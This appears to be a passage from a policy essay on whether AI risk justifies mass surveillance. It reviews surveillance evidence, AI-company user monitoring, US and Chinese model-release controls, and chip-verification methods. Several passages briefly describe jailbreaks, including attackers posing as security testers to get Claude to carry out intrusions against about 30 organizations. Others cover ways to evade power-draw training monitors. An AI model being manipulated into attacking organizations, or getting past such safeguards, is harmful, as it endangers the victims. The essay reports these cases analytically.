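A government would use much the same system to find people planning an attack as to find people planning a protest. The case for building such a system depends on it finding the attackers, and premise 3 concerns its effects on everyone else. Governments have already run several large surveillance systems, and researchers have studied some of them closely.

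### What the American phone records prevented

From late 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected nearly all the call records of certain American phone companies. These showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts started with a number that an official had reason to link to terrorism, then looked up its contacts, their contacts and the contacts of those contacts. If everybody had 100 contacts and no two people shared any, one suspect would lead to a million others. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the programme in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, then investigated it with access to classified files.

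The board's chairman told Congress that the board had found no threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to an investigation (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). The board knew of no case in which the programme had helped to stop an attack or directly helped to uncover an unknown plot. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who wasn't planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. When the records were useful, they mostly added leads about known suspects or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection.

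The programme could have been useful despite going seven years without a success. A programme that stopped a plot every two years and four months on average would still have a 5% chance of stopping none in seven years. The programme may also have deterred plotters from using phones, which no case file would show. Two of the board's five members opposed its recommendation to end the programme. But the government had every reason to give the board its best examples, and none of them showed the programme stopping a plot.

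PCLOB reviewed a narrower programme more favourably in July 2014. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the NSA collects the messages of selected foreigners abroad, and the board credited this with first revealing unknown terrorists or plots in about 30 cases. The British security service MI5 made 20,042 applications to search bulk phone records similar to the NSA's in 2015, and an official review the next year found them valuable. The NSA had searched its own records with only about 300 starting numbers in 2012. In both countries, however, analysts mainly used the records to learn more about people they already suspected, whereas Bostrom's argument depends on a system that can find plotters whom nobody suspects.

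### Why rare plotters are hard to find

Suppose a detector flags 99% of plotters and clears 99% of innocent people. If a government applies it to a billion people, of whom a thousand are plotters, it flags 990 plotters and about 10 million innocent people. Only about one flagged person in 10,000 is a plotter.

Until recently, nobody could have followed up so many false alarms. At eight hours per case, 10 million cases would keep 40,000 officers busy for a year. If an AI model could do the same work for $1 a case, the total cost would be $10 million.

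The table shows what happens if two AI reviewers, each also 99% accurate, check the flagged cases in turn. The third column assumes that each reviewer's mistakes are independent of the others'. The last column assumes that one in ten of the innocent people the detector flagged will look guilty to every reviewer, perhaps because they are novelists researching bombs or chemists with unusual hobbies.

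| | Plotters still flagged | Innocents still flagged, independent mistakes | Innocents still flagged, some shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 990 | 10 million | 10 million |
| After one AI review | 980 | 100,000 | 1.09 million |
| After two AI reviews | 970 | 1,000 | 1.001 million |

If reviewers make independent mistakes, one review leaves about a hundred innocent people on the list for every plotter, the ratio Bostrom thinks the public would accept after losing a few cities. After a second review, a person who is still flagged is almost as likely to be a plotter as not. If reviewers all make the same mistakes, about a million innocent people stay on the list no matter how many reviewers look at them.

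Reviewers are unlikely to make independent mistakes unless they look at different evidence. A model that rereads the same messages will mostly repeat its first misjudgement, so the second check might need bank records and the third might need footage from a camera in the person's home. The system would then spare most of the 10 million people from arrest by looking much further into their lives. If each review cost $1, a government could also have a model read the files of all one billion people for $1 billion, and would have no reason to start with a crude filter.

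More rounds of review can't catch the plotters whom the detector missed, and each round mistakenly clears about ten more. Because review is cheap, the authorities could afford to flag more people at the start and so catch more plotters. But to stop Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, police might have to catch 99.999% of attackers, and it would be very hard to verify that a system could do so. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one plotter in 100,000, testers would have to try it on about 300,000 plotters without a miss. They could hire actors to stage attempts, but these would cover only the methods that the testers had thought of.

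The High-tech Panopticon would have one advantage over phone records, because it would look for acts rather than suspicious patterns. An officer alerted to a man carrying two sheets of glass could check the video and see that he is mending a window. But the Panopticon would also run all the time, and if it wrongly flagged a random 1% of people each day, 97% of the population would set off at least one false alarm within a year.

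### What it costs the people it watches

Some of the longest-lasting damage on record from surveillance is in East Germany. By 1989 the Stasi had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million people. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) examines whether places with more informers fared worse after German reunification in 1990. Because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already unhappy, the study compares nearby places on opposite sides of administrative borders and uses regional differences in how the Stasi organized its work.

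Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch found that more spying led to persistently lower trust in other people and in institutions. In an earlier version of the study (2016), they also reported lower self-employment, higher unemployment and more people moving away throughout the 1990s and 2000s.

This design only compares more spying with less, because the whole country lived under the same dictatorship. It also assumes that the Stasi's regions didn't differ in other ways that affected trust. Some of the damage may be specific to the use of informers. When East Germans gained the right to read their Stasi files, some learned that a friend or spouse had reported on them. Surveillance by software might do less harm to trust between neighbours, but there is no obvious reason it would do less harm to trust in the state.

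Surveillance can also discourage people from reading about sensitive subjects. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracked views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks from January 2012 to August 2014. When Snowden's disclosures began, monthly views fell suddenly by about 30%. Without the Hamas article, which drew huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza, the drop was just under 25%. Views of the remaining articles had been growing by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures, and shrank by about 26,000 a month afterwards. With the Hamas article included, the long-term trend didn't change significantly.

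English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its views that month, so some of the 25% drop in views of the terrorism articles had nothing to do with terrorism. If those articles would have lost 15% anyway, their views were about 12% below the expected level.

Penney had no true control group, since the news could reach everybody. Instead, he used articles about domestic security agencies, which people have less reason to fear reading. In one analysis, page views fell by 19% for these articles and by about 26% for the most sensitive terrorism articles. In another, the drops were 7% and about 25%. The terrorism articles therefore lost between 7 and 18 percentage points more, depending on the analysis. Fear of surveillance is the most likely explanation, but 32 monthly totals are too few to estimate its effect precisely.

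The NSA had been collecting phone records for more than a decade by then, so readers changed their behaviour because they found out about it. This is awkward for people who want surveillance under democratic supervision. Voters need to know about a surveillance system to hold it to account, but that knowledge makes some of them more careful about what they read.

In China, surveillance technology seems to work well against protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched reports of local unrest with about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), the local police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter.

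Testing whether the purchases worked was harder, because police buy most where unrest is worst. Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects how likely protests are but is outside police control. In areas with one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, protest-friendly weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. It had less than half its usual effect where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, although cameras alone did not suppress unrest.

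The one-quarter figure is shaky. In two of the four versions of the analysis, it is significant only at the looser 10% level. Only the weather was random, not the AI purchases, so police who bought AI may have become more effective in other ways at the same time. But AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no such effect, so the results don't simply show that modern, well-run places are calmer. Beraja and colleagues don't think that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

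They also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying the technology, which leaves a regime with fewer people who might refuse an order. Companies that won security contracts after local unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting, so surveillance tools proliferate too.

### How powers grow and who cuts them back

The PCLOB warned of "mission creep", the gradual use of a power for things its creators didn't intend. The phone programme was an example. Congress had allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The government used that law to collect nearly everybody's phone records for a different agency, before there was any investigation they could be relevant to. The board concluded that the law didn't permit this.

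Other powers have grown in similar ways. Congress intended Section 702 for spying on foreigners abroad, but the FBI can also search the collected communications for information about Americans. A court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches. The people searched for included protesters arrested after the police killing of George Floyd and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

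In 2008 the council of Poole, an English seaside town, followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. It did so under a surveillance law best known as a tool against terrorism and serious crime. Singapore's government promised that data from its COVID-19 contact-tracing programme would be used only for contact tracing, then admitted in January 2021 that the police could use it in criminal investigations.

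In most of these cases, a court or legislature later intervened. A British tribunal ruled against Poole, and Parliament later required councils to get a magistrate's approval for such operations. Singapore's parliament limited police use of the tracing data to seven kinds of serious crime. In 2014, the EU's highest court struck down a law that had required phone and internet companies to keep everyone's records for at least six months.

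In May 2015 an American appeals court ruled the phone programme unlawful, and the next month Congress replaced it with one in which phone companies kept the records. The NSA ended the replacement in 2019, after it had cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation.

But the remedies came late and were sometimes partial. The public learned of the phone programme more than 11 years after it began, and the secret court that approved it from 2006 heard only the government's side. Congress set up the PCLOB in its present form in 2007, but the board's last seat stayed empty until days before the first Snowden stories appeared. In 2024 a proposal to require a warrant before the FBI searches Section 702 data for information about Americans failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 vote. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the PCLOB's three Democratic members,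 leaving too few members to issue new reports as a board.

### What AI adds

Surveillance used to be limited by how much people could read. The Stasi had about one employee or informer for every 60 inhabitants of East Germany. At that ratio, watching the world's 8 billion people would take more than 130 million employees and informers. AI models can read, listen and recognize faces, so they would need far fewer people.

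In 2025 US immigration agents started identifying people in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. According to emails that 404 Media obtained, the app relies on a system that the government built for checking travellers at the border, which is a case of mission creep. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after journalists reported that the unit was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers.

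The most public fight over AI surveillance is between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes a court opinion on how the dispute began. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and in late February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording.

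Anthropic refused. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department soon ordered it removed within 180 days.

The right to do anything lawful would permit a good deal of surveillance, though demanding that right isn't the same as planning mass surveillance. US agencies can, for example, buy records of Americans' movements from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI model could combine them with other purchased data into a detailed account of almost anyone's life. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that AI-driven mass surveillance presents "serious, novel risks to our fundamental liberties".

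Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, agreed with Anthropic's decision to sue but thought its red lines needed refinement, and asked what the company meant by "mass surveillance". The phrase could cover only reading everybody's messages, or it could also cover searching purchased location data for one suspect.

Courts have so far disagreed about the government's designations of Anthropic. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk.

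Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

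These lawsuits are about whether the government may exclude a supplier, not whether it may use AI to watch Americans. Even if Anthropic wins, the department can look for a company with fewer objections. A contract is a weak substitute for a law, and few people would want private companies to decide permanently what an elected government may do. But Anthropic's terms at least made the question public, whereas it took a leak to do that for the phone records.

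### Whether institutions decide the outcome

The record doesn't support premise 3 in its simple form, because it is hard to find a democracy that mass surveillance alone turned into a dictatorship. The NSA held the phone records of much of the US population for years, and the PCLOB found mistakes but no sign of deliberate abuse by officials. Newspapers could still expose the programme, and a court could still rule against it. In East Germany and China, the dictatorship came first, and surveillance helped it keep control.

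That is only moderately reassuring. Collecting phone records is far less intrusive than putting a camera around every neck, so no democracy has yet tested anything like the Panopticon. The institutions also have to keep working for as long as the system exists. The removal of the PCLOB's members shows that a new government can disable a watchdog within days of taking office while the surveillance it oversaw continues.

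More complete surveillance would probably also be harder to correct. Nearly all the corrections began when somebody outside the system found out what it was doing, often from an insider or a journalist. The PCLOB expected the phone programme alone to make sources warier of talking to reporters. A system that could catch 99.999% of people secretly assembling a bomb could easily detect a contractor secretly copying files. It would probably have caught Snowden before he reached a reporter, and the public might never have learned what needed correcting.

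## How companies and governments already restrict AI and monitor its users

Developers of closed AI models already read some of what their customers type, ban people who break the rules and occasionally call the police. In 2026 governments also began deciding who may use the strongest models. Most of these arrangements are less than two years old, but they offer some evidence on whether restricting AI brings surveillance and centralized power.

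### How companies watch their users

In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company handles suspicious ChatGPT accounts (O'Leary, 2026). Software flags an account, and a person then decides whether the user broke the rules and whether to tell the police. A banned user can appeal, but only to OpenAI. Users may never find out that the company reported them to the police. OpenAI also asks some business customers for government ID before they can use certain advanced models.

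Stronger models have brought more monitoring. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic admitted that this hurt its relations with customers. About three months later, it introduced a milder arrangement for businesses. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the company says this protects privacy just as well as keeping no data, while still letting it police malicious use. If so, better engineering can undo some of the extra surveillance.

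The best argument for monitoring is that it has caught real attackers. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude to attack about 30 organizations, and it linked the group to the Chinese state. Claude carried out most of the attack after the group told it that they were testing security for a legitimate firm. Anthropic spent about ten days tracing the accounts, banned them and warned the victims. It could do this only because the attackers used Claude through Anthropic's own service, whereas nobody monitors privately run copies of a model like GLM-5.3.

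However, Anthropic caught the group only after it had broken into a few of its targets. Companies' threat reports also cover only the misuse they detected, so the reports don't show how much the companies missed. And a banned attacker can now switch to an open-weight model that is much better at hacking than anything freely available in 2025.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In the case that has most affected the debate, monitoring did not prevent an attack. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had flagged and banned the attacker's account in June 2025, but it didn't tell the police because its reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. Some employees had urged the company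 to alert the police, according to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa.

The ban achieved little, since the attacker had a second account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered that account only after the attacker's name became public. She also wrote that the company had loosened its criteria for contacting the police, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method or a time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the first account.

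It is hard to know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and the police had already visited the home several times over mental-health concerns. Looser reporting criteria will also expose many harmless people to a police visit. If one user in 100,000 met them each year, a service with 500 million users would report 5,000 people, very few of whom would ever have killed anyone.

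Since the shooting, nearly all the political pressure has been for more reporting. On September 21, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. Their central claim relies on a duty to warn the police that no court has applied to an AI company (Sharma, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The province's attorney general also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Owen and Hayes want Canada to regulate chatbots under an online harms law (*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*).

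CIPPIC objects that companies now decide when to report a user and that nobody holds them accountable for mistakes. A law could set a public threshold and let courts review it. But it would also make a company's private monitoring more like police work. Companies that faced penalties only for failing to report would tend to report too much.

OpenAI has been less willing to share information with the provincial government. The attorney general said it refused to hand over the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In October it was also fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Users have good reason to want a company to resist government demands for their conversations,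 but in this case resistance also makes it harder for outsiders to judge OpenAI's decision.

### Who gets the strongest models

Companies can also reduce misuse by choosing their customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about a dozen large organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic chose the organizations itself, based roughly on whether many other people depended on their software.

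Anthropic later began releasing its strongest models in pairs. By September anyone could use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 was only for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. The company did the same in November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Most users need no vetting, but they get a model that refuses more requests. Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad.

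Early access helped defenders find and fix many flaws. Besides the 10,000 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's researchers counted, Mozilla used a single Firefox release to fix 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. But GLM-5.3 could still break into later versions of the browser that autumn. Nobody knows how many attacks the early access prevented.

### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

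On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together. The director of the NSA would use a classified test of hacking ability to help decide which models the scheme covered.

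The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and it gives nobody a right to challenge officials' decisions in court. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system this way, because he would have needed a statute and the order cites none.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models. Anthropic said that officials gave no detailed reasons but seemed to believe that someone had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. According to the company, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it revealed a few minor, known flaws that other commercial models, including GPT-5.5, could also find.

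The order probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security. The act lets the department privately inform a company by letter that it needs an export licence. The department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one so broadly. Export rules are a strained fit for AI models, according to Harvard Law Review. One obstacle is that the category covering model weights would have come from a Biden-era rule that Trump officials rescinded in May 2025. If the 2018 act was the basis for the order, Anthropic would have had trouble challenging it, because Congress exempted decisions under the act from most ordinary court review.

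Anthropic negotiated instead, and the department lifted the controls on June 30 after the company made several security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Customers regained access to both models the next day, 19 days after losing it.

The government may have had good reasons, and the shutdown gave Anthropic time to strengthen its safeguards. But if Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, an attacker could have done the same thing with OpenAI's model. Outsiders can't settle this because only one side has published its account. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military contracts, which made the government's motives harder to judge.

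### Licensing without a law

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it offered the model only to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news". By July 8 the administration had approved a full launch.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, since companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. He also calls it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare. He mainly fears that officials could abuse the scheme, for example by secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. He offers no evidence that this has happened, and he accepts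 that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions, subject to public disclosure and court review.

The administration finished the framework around August 1 and kept it secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites sources who said that during a review, companies are supposed to store the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and keep detailed logs of everyone who uses it. This monitoring therefore applies to the developer's staff rather than the public.

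Much of the industry knows as little about the framework as the public does. Leading companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta heard about it at the White House, but Fortune (2026) reported that others didn't know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the documents in August and sued in September.

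On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that 28 of them identify trusted partners. Officials said they withheld those 28 partly because the names came from confidential customer lists. The scheme has therefore given the government some knowledge of who uses the strongest models, but the public can't see whom the government approved.

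De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, supports reviewing powerful models before release but thinks this much secrecy is unnecessary. She points out that older export rules kept the government's assessment methods classified but published exact thresholds, such as encryption key length, so companies could tell in advance whether the rules applied to them. By August roughly 100 organizations had access to restricted models, but she found no published criteria for choosing those organizations and no way for developers to appeal a decision.

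### China's draft controls and three state laws

AsiaOne reported that on October 16 China's commerce ministry proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

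The exemption is sensible, since nobody can recall published weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. If China's simplified licence applies to new open-weight models, officials could stop a dangerous one before release, but they could also approve every model. The proposal is still a draft, though ChinaTalk reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

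The American order of June 12 did nearly the opposite by cutting foreigners off from a service whose developer could monitor and ban them. The later framework left open-weight models unrestricted. Both governments have so far avoided restricting models that anyone can already download.

Three American states have chosen to regulate AI developers rather than users. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers, it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the smallest covered company's annual revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.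 Illinois will be the first state to also require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

None of these laws requires companies to monitor their users for the police or limits who can get a model. They also target larger disasters than the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed or injured about 33 people. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. There is little evidence so far about whether the laws prevent harm, since two of the three haven't taken effect.

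### How much surveillance and central power came with these restrictions

| Arrangement | Who is watched | Who decides | Appeal | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company monitoring | Users of closed models | The company | To the company | Cut short some attacks, missed Tumbler Ridge |
| Early access to Mythos Preview | Organizations seeking access | Anthropic | None outside the company | Defenders fixed many flaws |
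| June 12 export order | Nobody new | Commerce Department | Negotiation, in practice | Two models unavailable for 19 days |
| US review framework | Developers' staff and trusted partners | NSA director and other officials | None published | Unknown |
| China's draft | Exporters | Commerce ministry | Unclear | None yet |
| State laws | Large developers | State officials | Courts | Published safety plans in California |

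In the United States, central power grew much faster than surveillance. Within 24 days, the government went from disclaiming any licensing system to asking OpenAI to hold back a model, without a new law from Congress. Monitoring of users also grew, but mostly inside companies and in smaller steps. The two halves of premise 2 are therefore partly separable, because a government can control who gets a closed model by telephoning a few executives, without watching the public.

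However, none of these mild measures stopped proliferation, so the cases don't show whether such measures can. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview within five months. The cases also come mostly from one administration and a handful of companies, during a period with no AI-enabled catastrophe. After a catastrophe, voters might accept far more intrusive monitoring, as Canadian politics after Tumbler Ridge suggests on a small scale, or Congress might replace private requests with published rules. Six months of events is too little evidence to judge which is more likely.

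The June shutdown could encourage more surveillance. The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic also cut off Americans because, it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. If it had checked everybody's passport beforehand, it could have kept its American customers. Any company that expects another such order now has a commercial reason to identify its users.

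## Technical tests of verifying AI development without watching everyone

Governments would have less reason to check users' identities if they could control AI while companies are still training it. Training the strongest models takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which are easier to monitor than people. If inspectors could prevent dangerous training by supervising a few factories and data centres, premise 2 would be wrong, at least about future models.

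### Why large training runs can be counted

Almost every advanced AI chip depends on the same few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC makes nearly all the advanced chips, and three firms make the fast memory the chips need. Governments could therefore register each new chip at the factory and track it to a data centre.

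Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Large sites are also hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. The table gives size in H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. The last column assumes each chip averages 40% of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second.

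| Chips | Power | What an observer might notice | Calculations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Uses as much electricity as 80,000 homes | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers beside a small building | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits inside a 12-metre container | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10,000 chips. One automated classifier recognized every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten also can't rule out that a government could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

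Proposed international agreements would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. A container of 100 chips could exceed the lowest limit in under ten months, while a site with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to exceed the highest. Satellites could therefore handle much of the verification under a high limit but very little under a low one.

### Reports from cloud providers

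Many developers rent their chips, so a cloud provider can report any customer who rents enough for a large training run. To do this, the provider needs to know who the customer is, how many chips they use and for how long, but not what they type.

The United States has begun to regulate such rentals. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop companies from getting around chip export controls by renting the chips remotely. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres using advanced American chips need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule restricts certain customers regardless of how dangerous their models are.

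A customer can evade reporting by splitting one training run among several providers, so that each sees only a small job. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call this "compute structuring" in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, and think providers would struggle to detect it without sharing information about their customers. Reporting also misses companies that own their chips, unless the law covers them separately.

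### Checking where chips are

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 km away. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

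Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, writes that engineers have demonstrated such checks on H100s. In September 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared several methods in *Tracking AI Chips*. They recommend these checks, backed by physical inspections, but warn of "significant shortcomings" that policymakers have mostly overlooked. They expect the checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost".

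The US Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require location checks on chips. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that a House committee approved it in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro over chips allegedly diverted to China. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

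On November 30, Nvidia began requiring newer cloud providers outside the United States to run its location-checking software, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. The system covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch's count. Nvidia had earlier declined to say whether the software could prevent smuggling (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible*, 2026).

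A smuggler could defeat the location check by extracting a chip's key and putting it in a decoy at the approved address. Disconnecting the chip would also hide it, although a missing response would be a reason to send an inspector. A chip at the approved address may still be used to train a forbidden model.

### Checking what chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical ways to check what chips are running: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use.

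With the right features, a chip could keep a signed record of the programs it ran, which inspectors could compare with what its owner declared. Some of the necessary security features are already common because cloud customers want protection from hackers. Using them to verify a treaty is harder because the chip's owner may try to tamper with it, and a foreign inspector may suspect the manufacturer of building in a back door. Baker and colleagues think determined cheats could get around the technical methods until engineers develop these methods much further.

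Recording devices could work with existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures a cluster's traffic so that inspectors can later check it against the declared work. The design is still schematic, and a cable that inspectors overlooked would bypass the gateway.

Sensors are the furthest along in testing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their software used five seconds of current readings to classify the chip as training a model, running a finished one or doing something else, with 97% accuracy.

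They then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways. Their detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had not seen the disguise before. It caught the fourth, which mixes small training updates with ordinary use, 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%, so a cheater would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish on schedule.

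Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson recorded a chip's supply current during permitted work, and the monitor flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

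At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them, because a large training run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once. A worse problem is that the operator can spoil the recording of permitted work used to calibrate the monitor. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording made the monitor miss one form of hidden training. The monitor still detected undisguised training, so a simple test wouldn't have revealed the problem. He used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, so nobody knows how well the method works on a cluster.

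Measuring how much a chip has computed is harder than recognizing training. The same calculation can use more or less energy depending on the numbers involved and how precisely the chip stores them. An operator can therefore do the declared work efficiently, claim that it used more energy, and use the difference for hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that one way of doing this could hide work equal to at least 41% of a machine's declared capacity. In the worst case, the power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of that capacity, because the hidden work might use a faster number format. Extra restrictions, including letting inspectors rerun the declared work, cut the limit to 5.9%, which at a site with 100,000 chips is still the work of 5,900 chips.

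### Checking training records and inspecting sites
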